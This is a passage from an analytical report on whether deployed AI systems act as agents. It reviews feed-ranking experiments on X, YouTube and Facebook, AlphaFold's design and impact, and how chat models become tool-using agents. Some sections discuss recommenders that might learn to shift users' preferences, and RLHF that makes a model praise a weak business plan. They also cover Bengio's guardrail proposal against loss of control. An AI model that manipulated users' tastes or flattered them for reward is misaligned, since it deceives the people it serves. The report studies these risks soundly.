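Removing a ranked feed may have no effect because the ranking has already changed people. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested this possibility on X without the company's involvement. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to the ranked "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks and surveyed them before and after. Of the 4,965 people in the final sample, 76 percent had used the ranked feed before the experiment and 24 percent the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching in both directions.

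The effects below are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. For attitudes, a positive number means a more conservative or pro-Kremlin position.

| Outcome | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
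| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of turning the ranking on are statistically significant except the last, but none of the effects of turning it off are statistically significant. Of the people who switched to the ranked feed, 25 percent called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

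The posts in the ranked feed had almost five times as many likes on average. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and it cut posts from news organizations by 58 percent. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turns the ranking off still follows those accounts and sees their posts, which could explain why the 2020 experiment at Facebook found no effect on attitudes.

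The explanation is plausible but uncertain. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may react differently from other users. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the difference between the effects of turning the ranking on and turning it off, but the researchers could not adjust for personality. The effect also seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents. Party loyalty did not change, and the University of St.Gallen suggests in its summary that such identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

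Even with these limits, the experiment is good evidence that a deployed recommender changed some users' opinions. It doesn't show that the recommender selected conservative posts in order to change opinions. The ranking code that X published in March 2023 scored posts by a weighted sum of predicted responses, such as likes and replies. Such a scorer would select the same posts even if nobody's opinions ever changed. Engagement did rise, but people may have found the ranked posts more interesting whether or not their opinions changed.

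### Separating the recommender from the viewer

A feed full of partisan videos may reflect the recommender's influence or the viewer's own taste. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues separated the two in an audit of YouTube published in 2024. They programmed bots to replay the viewing histories of real people, so that YouTube would recommend to each bot roughly what it recommended to the person. Some bots then kept copying the person's actual choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always playing the first suggestion. Any difference between what the two kinds of bot watched was due to the person's own choices.

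On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people had. The difference was largest for heavy viewers of partisan videos, so YouTube's recommender was moving them toward the center. When bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos, the sidebar suggestions lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while the homepage changed more slowly. These results count against Russell's suggestion that recommenders push people toward extremes, at least on YouTube at the time of the audit.

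But a bot can't become angrier or develop a new interest, so this kind of audit measures only how a recommender responds to a user. The audit in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) has the same limit. Researchers logged test accounts in to Twitter twice a day for about three weeks around the 2022 US midterm elections. At each login they collected the first 50 tweets from the ranked feed and the first 50 from the chronological one.

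In four experiments published in 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues tested how video recommendations affected nearly 9,000 people. They built a site that looked like YouTube and offered real YouTube videos, then altered YouTube's recommendations to make them politically balanced or slanted. The slanted recommendations affected what people watched but had little effect on their opinions about policy.

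This difference between viewing and opinions matters to Russell's argument because a recommender gains from a change in what people click even if their politics stay the same. But a person's preferences have shifted only if they want different videos on a later visit, when the suggestions are no longer slanted. Choosing a suggested video during one visit doesn't show this, and short experiments are a poor way to find out whether it happens.

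### Whether hostile posts pay

A recommender trained on engagement will favor hostile posts if people respond to them, even when the posts have no lasting effect on anyone. For an audit published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked about 800 Twitter users in February 2023 to judge tweets that the ranking algorithm had picked for them and tweets from their chronological feeds. The algorithm picked more angry tweets and more attacks on the other political side than appeared in the chronological feeds, and users said the political tweets it picked made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer those political tweets to the ones in their chronological feeds.

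The researchers also simulated a feed ranked by what users said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility but may have favored users' own political side. The audit is good evidence that ranking by engagement can give people posts they don't want, but it measured their immediate reactions to tweets, not whether their opinions or tastes changed over time.

In an experiment published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues measured the effect of hostile posts. Their browser extension reordered the X feeds of about 1,250 volunteers during the 2024 US election campaign, moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down. After ten days, this had changed the gap between users' feelings toward the two parties by about two points on a 100-point scale. X had no part in the experiment, so the company could not have adjusted its ranking to suit the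 researchers.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended this technique to Facebook, Reddit and X together. Their extension altered the feeds of desktop users for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants were randomly divided among the ordinary rankings and five alternatives:

- moving up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning
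- doing the same while moving insults and outrage down
- replacing political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- replacing posts on political and social issues with ones likely to interest both parties
- adding news from credible and politically varied outlets

Taken together, the alternatives reduced the researchers' index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in feelings toward the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has widened in the United States by 0.6 degrees a year on average over recent decades, so the effect equals about two and a half years of widening. People also reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms, and their well-being and knowledge of the news did not change.

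The result is less secure than the study's size suggests. Polarization was one of ten main outcomes, and the change was barely statistically significant. Participation also fell, from 5,700 survey responses before the election to 3,739 at the end, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that the people who left differed from those who stayed.

The figures for time spent are a better guide to what earns platforms money. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and by 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. If polarizing posts were the best way to keep people on X, replacing them should have reduced use there. The declines on Facebook and Reddit are harder to interpret, because some of the alternatives added or replaced posts, and people may have disliked the new posts for reasons unrelated to politics.

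Stray and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others in which toxic content did increase engagement. Both results can be correct, since an insult may attract more replies than an average post and still be less engaging than the best post available.

A *preference shift* would benefit the platform only if people who had become more hostile used it more because of that change. None of these experiments isolated such an effect. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, participants became slightly less polarized while their use of X rose, the opposite of what one would expect if polarization kept people there.

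### Company documents and court cases

In 2021 The Washington Post reported, based on leaked documents, that starting in 2017 Facebook's ranking had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. In September 2020 the company cut the angry face's weight to zero. People then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and one document reported that their activity on Facebook did not fall.

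In this case, people chose the weight that promoted angry posts. The ranking algorithm did not learn to make users angry, and the weight does not seem to have been increasing activity when the company removed it. The documents describe a poorly chosen objective that the company used for about three years.

The history of the 2020 emergency changes suggests a stronger commercial motive. Bagchi and colleagues cite Facebook employees who said, in internal documents and interviews, that the company withdrew the changes for the sake of growth. If they are right, the outer loop selected the ranking through managers, who compared versions and preferred one that helped the business despite its effect on misinformation. This is some employees' account, and others may describe the decision differently.

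Lawsuits over social media design have led to much larger sums. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that a $10 billion charge for a settlement with state attorneys general sharply reduced Meta's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. The settlement concerned the design of Facebook and Instagram and its effect on teenagers. Gerut also mentions a $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed in October, but that penalty was for the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, not the design of feeds.

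The states alleged that Meta had built features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, misled the public about the risks and collected data from children under 13, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026). The trial opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026 and ended eight days later, when Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years. About $5 billion of that depends on rival platforms adopting similar measures and agreeing to comparable payments, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). Jackson's *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (2026) notes that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and that the case ended before its chief executive testified or the jury reached a verdict. The size of the payment therefore doesn't establish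 that the feeds caused the harm.

The terms mostly limit when teenagers can use the platforms and what they see there:

| Feature | Default for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Night use | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block |
| Notifications | Blocked from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours |
| Counts of likes and reactions | Hidden |
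| Feed | Personalized, with the option of a non-personalized one |

The notification rule gives systems like Facebook's 2018 notification policy fewer hours to interrupt teenagers. That policy was closer to an agent than most recommenders. Of the terms listed by the California Attorney General's office, only the non-personalized feed affects ranking directly, and none restricts what the personalized ranking may optimize, such as immediate clicks or visits over the following month.

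In another case, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million earlier in 2026 for violating the state's consumer protection laws, according to News From The States. In May, Meta settled with a school district shortly before what would have been the first trial of its kind, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026). Thousands of similar suits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Those suits could bring out documents on how Meta chose its ranking objectives, which would be more useful to this report than another settlement figure.

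Regulation may also give researchers better evidence. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling the user, and Bagchi and colleagues argue that the law could support independent audits if regulators enforce it properly. In the United States, Meta must offer teenagers a non-personalized feed within four months of the settlement taking effect and intends to share data with an independent research foundation, according to Psychiatric Times (2026).

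Comparing teenagers who choose the new feed with those who don't would reveal little, because the groups would differ in other ways. On X, for example, people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more likely to have a college degree than those on the ranked feed. Meta could produce much better evidence by making the non-personalized feed the default for a random group of teenagers and following them for several years.

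### Years of use and longer horizons

None of these experiments lasted longer than about six months, whereas some people have used Twitter's ranked feed since it was introduced in 2016. A short experiment could easily miss slow effects. If a ranked feed widened the gap between someone's feelings toward the two parties by 0.1 degrees a month, the change after three months would be 0.3 degrees, much less than the effect that Stray and colleagues could barely detect. After ten years at the same rate, it would be 12 degrees. An effect could also level off after a month, as people get used to a new feed, and a three-month experiment would then have measured all of it.

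A longer experiment would also need many people. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations between two groups takes about 17,400 people in each. Surveying the same people before and after reduces the number needed, but keeping even a few thousand participants for years is difficult and expensive. Participants also change phones, move to other platforms and live through elections, any of which could affect their opinions more than the feed does.

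Experiments on individuals also miss effects that spread through other people. Politicians have no reason to change what they write when a few thousand volunteers see fewer hostile posts, but they might if a whole platform stopped rewarding hostility, and that would change everyone's feed. Stray and colleagues therefore expect that a platform could reduce polarization more than their extension did. For the same reason, an experiment that turns ranking off for a few users may understate how ranking affects the whole platform.

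The biggest gap in the evidence is about long-horizon strategies that recommenders might learn. None of the experiments compared recommenders that differed only in how far into the future their rewards extended. YouTube has run live tests of ranking trained on later rewards, but the published results cover watch time, views and satisfaction, not whether users wanted different things afterwards.

A company could test for such a strategy by training one recommender on immediate responses and another on responses over several weeks, then randomly assigning users to them. Some months later, it would show everyone the same random selection of items. If the two groups clicked on different things, the longer horizon would have changed users' preferences, although the change could still be a side effect of showing them different content.

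The third version would have the same long horizon as the second but use Everitt and colleagues' redesign, which gives credit only for clicks predicted from users' original preferences. If the second version kept showing new users an item that they rarely clicked and that changed their tastes, while the third version dropped it, that would be strong evidence that the second had learned to show the item because the change in tastes led to more clicks later. If both versions kept the item, its effect on users' tastes would probably be incidental. The company would need to train the prediction model on records from users who had seen randomly chosen items, to avoid the flaw that Kenton and colleagues found in the redesign. Only the platforms have enough users and control over training to run such a test at full scale.

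## AlphaFold and its use in biology

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for its second version, AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold is easy to classify as non-agentic because it returns a structure and stops. Its predictions also don't affect how proteins fold, whereas a recommender can change the people whose behavior it predicts.

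### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Fewer than one in a thousand known proteins has had its shape found by experiment. A computer can't feasibly check every possible shape, because even a small protein of 100 amino acids could have about 10⁴⁷ of them, by a 1969 estimate.

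*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) describes how AlphaFold 2 narrows down a protein's possible structures. The program first searches databases for related proteins, many from other species, and lines up their sequences. Suppose position 20 in the chain usually has a positive charge and position 75 a negative one, but in some species both charges are reversed. If the two positions touch, their opposite charges help hold the fold together, so a change in one would weaken the fold unless the other changed too. The paired changes therefore suggest that the positions are close together in the folded protein, although they are 55 places apart in the chain.

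The first part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position. The other has an entry for each pair of positions, such as 20 and 75, describing how the two relate in space. In each of 48 rounds, the network uses patterns in the sequence table to update the pair table, and the pair table influences which positions the network compares in the sequence table. An early sign that positions 20 and 75 touch can help the network interpret weaker patterns elsewhere.

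The network also treats pairs of positions as sides of triangles and uses two sides of each triangle to update the third. This helps it arrive at distances that fit together in one three-dimensional structure. For example, if position 20 is 5 ångströms from position 75 (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter), and position 75 is 6 ångströms from position 110, then positions 20 and 110 can be at most 11 ångströms apart.

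A second part, the structure module, turns this information into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point and repeatedly moves and rotates them. Neighbors in the chain can separate temporarily, so the module can correct one region without moving the rest. The program then feeds its results back through the whole network several times. Jumper and colleagues examined the intermediate structures of two proteins. One reached its final shape in the first few rounds, while the other, a difficult coronavirus protein, changed shape several times before settling.

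AlphaFold 2 also gives a confidence score, called pLDDT, for each amino acid. The score estimates how well the predicted structure reproduces the distances between nearby atoms, averaged over tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* lists the usual bands, in which a score of at least 90 out of 100 is very high and one below 50 is very low. A biologist can therefore use a region with high scores and disregard a low-scoring loop beside it.

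The training was mostly supervised learning. The network learned to reproduce structures that experimenters had published by April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The researchers then used an early version to predict about 350,000 more structures, and trained the final version on both the published structures and the high-confidence predictions.

In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) extended AlphaFold to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 3 replaces the Evoformer with a simpler network that processes related sequences less, according to *Analysing protein complexes in plant science*. It also builds structures differently, starting from randomly placed atoms and removing the noise in their positions step by step, according to *Comprehensive evaluation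 of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction*.

Judged by execution, feedback and horizon, AlphaFold looks like a tool. A person decides what to do with the structure it predicts. Its training objective covers only the errors in one prediction, so nothing a biologist does afterwards affects the score. Experimenters now use AlphaFold's predictions to help solve new structures, which go into the archive that later models can train on. This creates some feedback, but the objective doesn't reward influencing what experimenters deposit. AlphaFold's repeated passes resemble a search, but they change only the predicted structure.

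### The score at CASP14

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest that has taken place every two years since 1994. Teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released, so nobody can train on the answers. To calculate the main score, GDT_TS, assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and average the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. Percentages of 70, 90, 98 and 100, for example, give a score of 89.5.

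Hill and Stein report that the winning team's average rarely exceeded 40 through 2016. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 at CASP14 in 2020. The assessors had long treated 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Jumper and colleagues also found a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer protein chains without close relatives in the training data.

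AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops sharply when its search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it is much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins. Hill and Stein cite a comparison with about 100 experimental structures in which roughly 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully wrong. AlphaFold also typically predicts one default state, although many proteins switch between shapes as they work.

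### A free database

In July 2021, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) opened a free database of about 365,000 predicted protein structures. A year later it had more than 200 million. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* list 241,070,489 structures for version 6, and the home page of its *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now gives a total of over 260 million.

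The AlphaFold database had more than 3.4 million users in 190 countries by March 2026, according to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*. These users mostly retrieve stored predictions instead of running the model themselves.

Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilization, but not how it recognized sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. The researchers then proposed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognizes Bouncer, and they confirmed this with further experiments. AlphaFold's prediction helped them decide what to test, but they chose the question and ran the experiments themselves.

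### What changed in research

Two large studies have tried to measure AlphaFold's effect on science. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, analyzed about 5 million publications, patents and protein structures. They used citations to identify researchers whose work built on AlphaFold 2, and compared them with similar researchers in structural biology. Their employer, the Innovation Growth Lab, describes the study as independent and acknowledges Google DeepMind's support for it.

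Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure, for which AlphaFold's predictions added little, with proteins that got their first structure from AlphaFold. If the predictions mattered, research on the second group should have grown faster after 2021.

| Outcome | Change associated with AlphaFold 2 | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental structures submitted by researchers who built on it | +45% to +49% | Ampudia Vicente and Richardson |
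| Experimental structures submitted by the whole field | Almost none | Hill and Stein |
| Papers per researcher | +2.5% | Ampudia Vicente and Richardson |
| Papers on proteins without an earlier structure, relative to the rest | About +23% | Hill and Stein |
| Early drug tests on those proteins, relative to the rest | No significant change | Hill and Stein |

The first two results are hard to reconcile if AlphaFold caused the whole difference between adopters and other researchers. If a third of the field had adopted it and each adopter had submitted 45 percent more structures, the total would have risen by 15 percent. A likely explanation is that productive researchers were quicker to adopt AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they can't establish causation, and that a citation may greatly overstate how much someone uses a tool.

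Hill and Stein's design is better suited to finding a causal effect, but it isn't an experiment either. Research on proteins without structures was already growing slightly faster before 2021, so AlphaFold may account for less than the full 23 percent. The increase was still significant after they adjusted for the earlier trend. Their data on drug tests come mostly from published papers and patents. Companies leave much of this work unpublished, so an effect inside drug companies might not show up in the data.

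AlphaFold has changed how experimenters work, but it hasn't reduced the number of experiments. In X-ray crystallography, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backward from the pattern to the structure. The easiest way to do this is to start from the known structure of a similar protein. When no similar structure has been determined experimentally, an AlphaFold prediction can make the work easier by serving as the starting model. By early 2024, more than half of the crystal structures solved this way in such cases started from an AlphaFold prediction, counting only those that reported a starting model.

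A matched comparison summarized by ATTRACT suggests that the AlphaFold database reaches different researchers from the original method. It compared 659 papers that cited only the database with 659 that cited only the AlphaFold paper. Papers citing the database were more often about applications such as drug discovery and disease, while those citing the AlphaFold paper were more often about algorithms.

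### Scientific value without much revenue

AlphaFold's benefit comes mainly from giving researchers better starting points and enabling research that might not otherwise have happened, which is much harder to value than replaced experiments. Counting each of the 241 million structures in version 6 of the database as a saved $100,000 experiment would give a total of $24 trillion. That figure is far too high because nobody would have paid for most of those experiments, and the number of experiments people do has barely changed.

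Very little of that benefit reaches DeepMind as revenue. The database's license allows free commercial use, so a drug company can build on a prediction without paying for it. By the measures of deployed value used here, AlphaFold has many users and probably a large benefit to science, but little direct income.

Isomorphic Labs is the main attempt to make money from this research. Hassabis founded the drug-design company within Alphabet, Google's parent, in 2021. In January 2024 it announced partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth $82.5 million up front, with nearly $3 billion more possible if the projects succeeded. It also has a cancer-drug partnership with MSD, reported in November 2026 (Robinson, 2026, *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*).

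Investors have put in far more than the partners paid up front. The company's three announced funding rounds total $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). This funding reflects investors' expectations rather than the company's earnings. In its November 17 announcement of the latest round, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results and said it was moving its first programs toward clinical trials, so five years after its founding it had not yet tested a drug of its own in people.

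Trials will take years, and most drugs fail them. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives typical success rates of about 70 percent in the first phase, 33 percent in the second and 25 to 30 percent in the third, which together give a drug entering trials a 6 or 7 percent chance of passing all three. Isomorphic's drugs could do better than average, but there is no trial evidence yet. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. The closest candidate, zasocitinib, came from another company, Nimbus. Its status as an AI drug is disputed because Nimbus used physics-based simulation along with machine learning.

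### Why prediction was enough

Protein structure prediction was unusually well suited to a non-agentic tool. The structures being predicted don't change in response to the tool, whereas spammers and card fraudsters change their behavior to get past a classifier. A prediction made in 2021 can still be useful in 2026, so DeepMind could compute the predictions once and store them.

The training data already existed too. Experimenters had published around 150,000 unique protein structures since the 1970s. Reproducing them at $100,000 each would cost about $15 billion. Branwen argues that agents have an advantage because they can choose their own data, but scientists had already spent five decades choosing which proteins to study, and AlphaFold could learn from the results. AlphaFold shows that a tool can achieve state-of-the-art results when people have already chosen and collected the data.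 This doesn't refute Branwen's argument, because a system that chose its own experiments might have needed fewer of them.

Experiments can also check the answers. CASP co-founder John Moult told Randolph in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind had picked a problem where it could clearly tell whether it had succeeded. He added that several related problems remain unsolved, such as how proteins change shape and how other molecules bind to them. If too few experiments have been done to train a predictor for these problems, a system that can choose new experiments may have more of an advantage.

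Randolph's August 2026 article reports that DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team, although the database and prediction server remained available. Some members had moved to other Google projects or to Isomorphic Labs, and Jumper had announced a move to Anthropic. AlphaFold stayed useful without DeepMind turning it into an agent. Other developers still build specialized predictors. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open-source atlas of structures predicted by ESMFold2, a newer program.

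### Agents that call structure predictors

Researchers have also begun to connect structure predictors to agents. One of the clearest examples is the Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. A human researcher set the goal of designing nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) that bind to new variants of the coronavirus. A team of language-model agents then discussed the problem, chose the software and wrote much of the code.

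Their procedure started from known nanobodies and used a protein language model to suggest mutations. AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes, predicted how each candidate would fit against the virus's spike protein, and an older program called Rosetta estimated how tightly it would bind. The procedure combined the three programs' scores to choose which candidates to mutate further. People tested 92 of the resulting designs in a laboratory, and two showed improved binding to recent variants.

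Isomorphic Labs also combines structure prediction with agents. The company says the models in its drug design engine, IsoDDE, are more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how proteins and drug-like molecules fit together. It says it uses these models with "powerful proprietary agents" that reason about biological systems. A promotional article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026) reports that IsoDDE can generate and refine batches of molecules on its own over several days.

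Automatic refinement doesn't by itself make the whole system an agent. The system may select thousands of candidates and then only give chemists a list. It would more clearly be an agent if it also ordered the molecules, ran the laboratory tests and used the results to decide what to make next.

In the Virtual Lab, AlphaFold-Multimer did the same job as it would for a biologist working alone. The tool has lasted, much as expert systems survived inside other software, but agents have taken over some of the decisions about what to predict and what to do with the results. If a biologist examines ten structures a week and an agent requests 10,000, the use of structure predictors rises about a thousandfold, while the share of predictions that a person chose falls to about 0.1%.

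That kind of absorption began before research agents existed. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bordin, 2026) notes that major databases, viewers and analysis programs already include AlphaFold's predictions. A general-purpose agent that predicted structures as accurately as AlphaFold without calling a separate model would be a stronger case of agents replacing tools. The Virtual Lab's agents didn't do that, and Isomorphic was still building specialized predictors in 2026.

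## Chat assistants and their turn toward taking actions

Like AlphaFold, the language models that directed the Virtual Lab began as predictors. A language model first learns how texts usually continue. Developers then train it to answer requests, and since 2023 they have increasingly connected it to software that carries out the model's instructions. The same model can now answer a question in a chat window or spend an hour editing files, so chat assistants are a useful example of what it takes to turn a tool into an agent.

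### From next word to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its main training, called pretraining, lowers the average of this quantity over a huge collection of text:

−log *p*(next token | earlier tokens)

This score is best when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose "The meeting is on" continues with "Monday" in 70 percent of documents and with "Tuesday" in the rest. If the model gives "Monday" a probability of *q*, its average loss is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* is 0.7.

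For this reason, Bengio and colleagues argue that a pure text predictor is not goal-directed. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. They note that a classifier acquires a simple preference when its designers give one category twice the weight. In the example, doubling the weight on "Monday" raises the best *q* to 1.4/(1.4 + 0.3) = 0.82, so the model predicts "Monday" more often than it occurs.

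A model that only predicts text makes a poor assistant. Given a question about wine stains, it might continue with ten more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company addresses this, first by training the pretrained model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. After this step, often called instruction tuning, the model still predicts text, but it predicts what a good assistant would write.

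Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the ratings come from people's judgments. Typically, people compare two answers to the same request, and a separate reward model learns to give each answer a score *r* that fits their choices:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

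An answer that scores one point higher should win 73 percent of the comparisons. Training then raises the assistant's average score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. If β sets the strength of the penalty and π₀ is the earlier model's probability of giving an answer, the best new probability is proportional to:

π₀(answer) × e^(r/β)

Suppose the earlier model criticizes a weak business plan 70 percent of the time and praises it 30 percent of the time, and the reward model scores criticism at 1 and praise at 2. With β = 1, praise rises to 54 percent. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.5, it rises to 76 percent.

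The assistant now favors praise because praise scores higher, so it has a preference as Bengio and colleagues define the term. It can still be a tool by the definition used here, because its objective may cover only one answer and the user decides what to do with that answer. The preference concerns outcomes in the world if the reward depends on how an answer affects a person, as a user's thumbs-up does, but not if it depends only on the text, as when a program checks arithmetic.

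### A predictor without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose a different kind of AI, called Scientist AI, that would never acquire such preferences. They argue that a dangerous loss of control requires intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and would affect the world only by reporting probabilities.

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories about what caused the observed data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X*. In simplified form:

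P(*Y* | *X*) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(*Y* | *X*, theory)

Suppose the data make it 80 percent likely that an outbreak comes from a well and 20 percent likely that it spreads through the air. Closing the well would end the outbreak with a probability of 0.9 if the well theory is true and 0.1 if the air theory is true. The overall probability that closing the well would end the outbreak is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 0.9, which is overconfident.

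The design also separates facts from what people write about them. An ordinary language model learns to imitate text, including a company's statement that its drug is safe. Scientist AI would treat the statement as something the company had a reason to write, and estimate separately whether the drug is safe.

In theory, each question has one correct probability given the world model, so the AI can't choose an answer for its effect on the reader. A forecast could still influence the event it predicts, as route advice can, so Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen in a world where the AI didn't exist or had no influence.

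Scientist AI is a research plan, and a real neural network would only approximate the correct probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, whereas they think current training becomes riskier. They accept that other developers may keep building agents, so they propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks an agent's next action if it estimates that the chance of harm is too high. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent, so it could be expensive to run. A guarded agent is still more useful to a customer who wants a bug fixed than a probability that some fix will work.

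### The forklift and its driver

The computer scientist Boaz Barak offers another way to separate intelligence from agency. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, Barak (2023) points out that a weak person driving a forklift can outlift a champion weightlifter. In this practical sense, strength belongs to the person and the machine together. A large text predictor could supply intelligence to a person or an AI agent in the same way.

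Barak claimed that most of an agent's intelligence would come from a predictor, because developers can train it on stored text without waiting for the results of actions. In a discussion of the essay, he estimated that 99.9 percent of the computation behind GPT-3.5 had gone into prediction. He didn't deny that agents would be useful, or that developers could make one out of a predictor. He argued that if many agents share the same predictor, a world of competing agents is more likely than one dominated by a single agent, though it might not be safer.

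Branwen rejected the idea that language models show little agency. He argued that people pursue goals, so a model trained to predict what people write learns to imitate agents. He noted that the models write plans even when nobody asks for them, and that users connected GPT-3 to a computer's command line within weeks of getting access to the model in 2020.

The two positions can be reconciled. A predictor asked to continue the record of a chess game will produce moves that aim at winning, because the players wanted to win. But if the players are beginners, the best prediction is often a blunder. The predictor imitates the pursuit of a goal but has no preference about whether anyone reaches it. This difference hardly matters to a company that wants to sell an agent, because a good enough imitation of a programmer fixing a bug will fix the bug.

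Barak's estimate is also a poor guide to behavior, because in the business-plan example a little reinforcement learning was enough to make praise more common than criticism. Developers have since used far more reinforcement learning than they did for GPT-3.5, so the predictor's share of the computation has probably fallen.

### The loop that adds actions

A chat assistant becomes able to act when an ordinary program runs it in a loop. Programmers call the functions that the program offers, such as a web search or a command that runs tests, "tools", which is a different use of the word from the one in this report. The loop works as follows:

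1. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available functions.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a *tool call*, a piece of structured text that names a function and its inputs.
3. The program runs the function and adds the result to the text.
4. The program sends the longer text back to the model, which returns the next call or the answer.

Suppose a programmer asks why a shop's checkout test fails. The model outputs a command to run the tests, and the result shows the wrong tax on Canadian orders. It then outputs commands to read the tax file, correct it and run the tests again. When they pass, it reports what it changed. The model only receives and returns text, and the surrounding program carries out the commands. This is essentially the main loop that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011.

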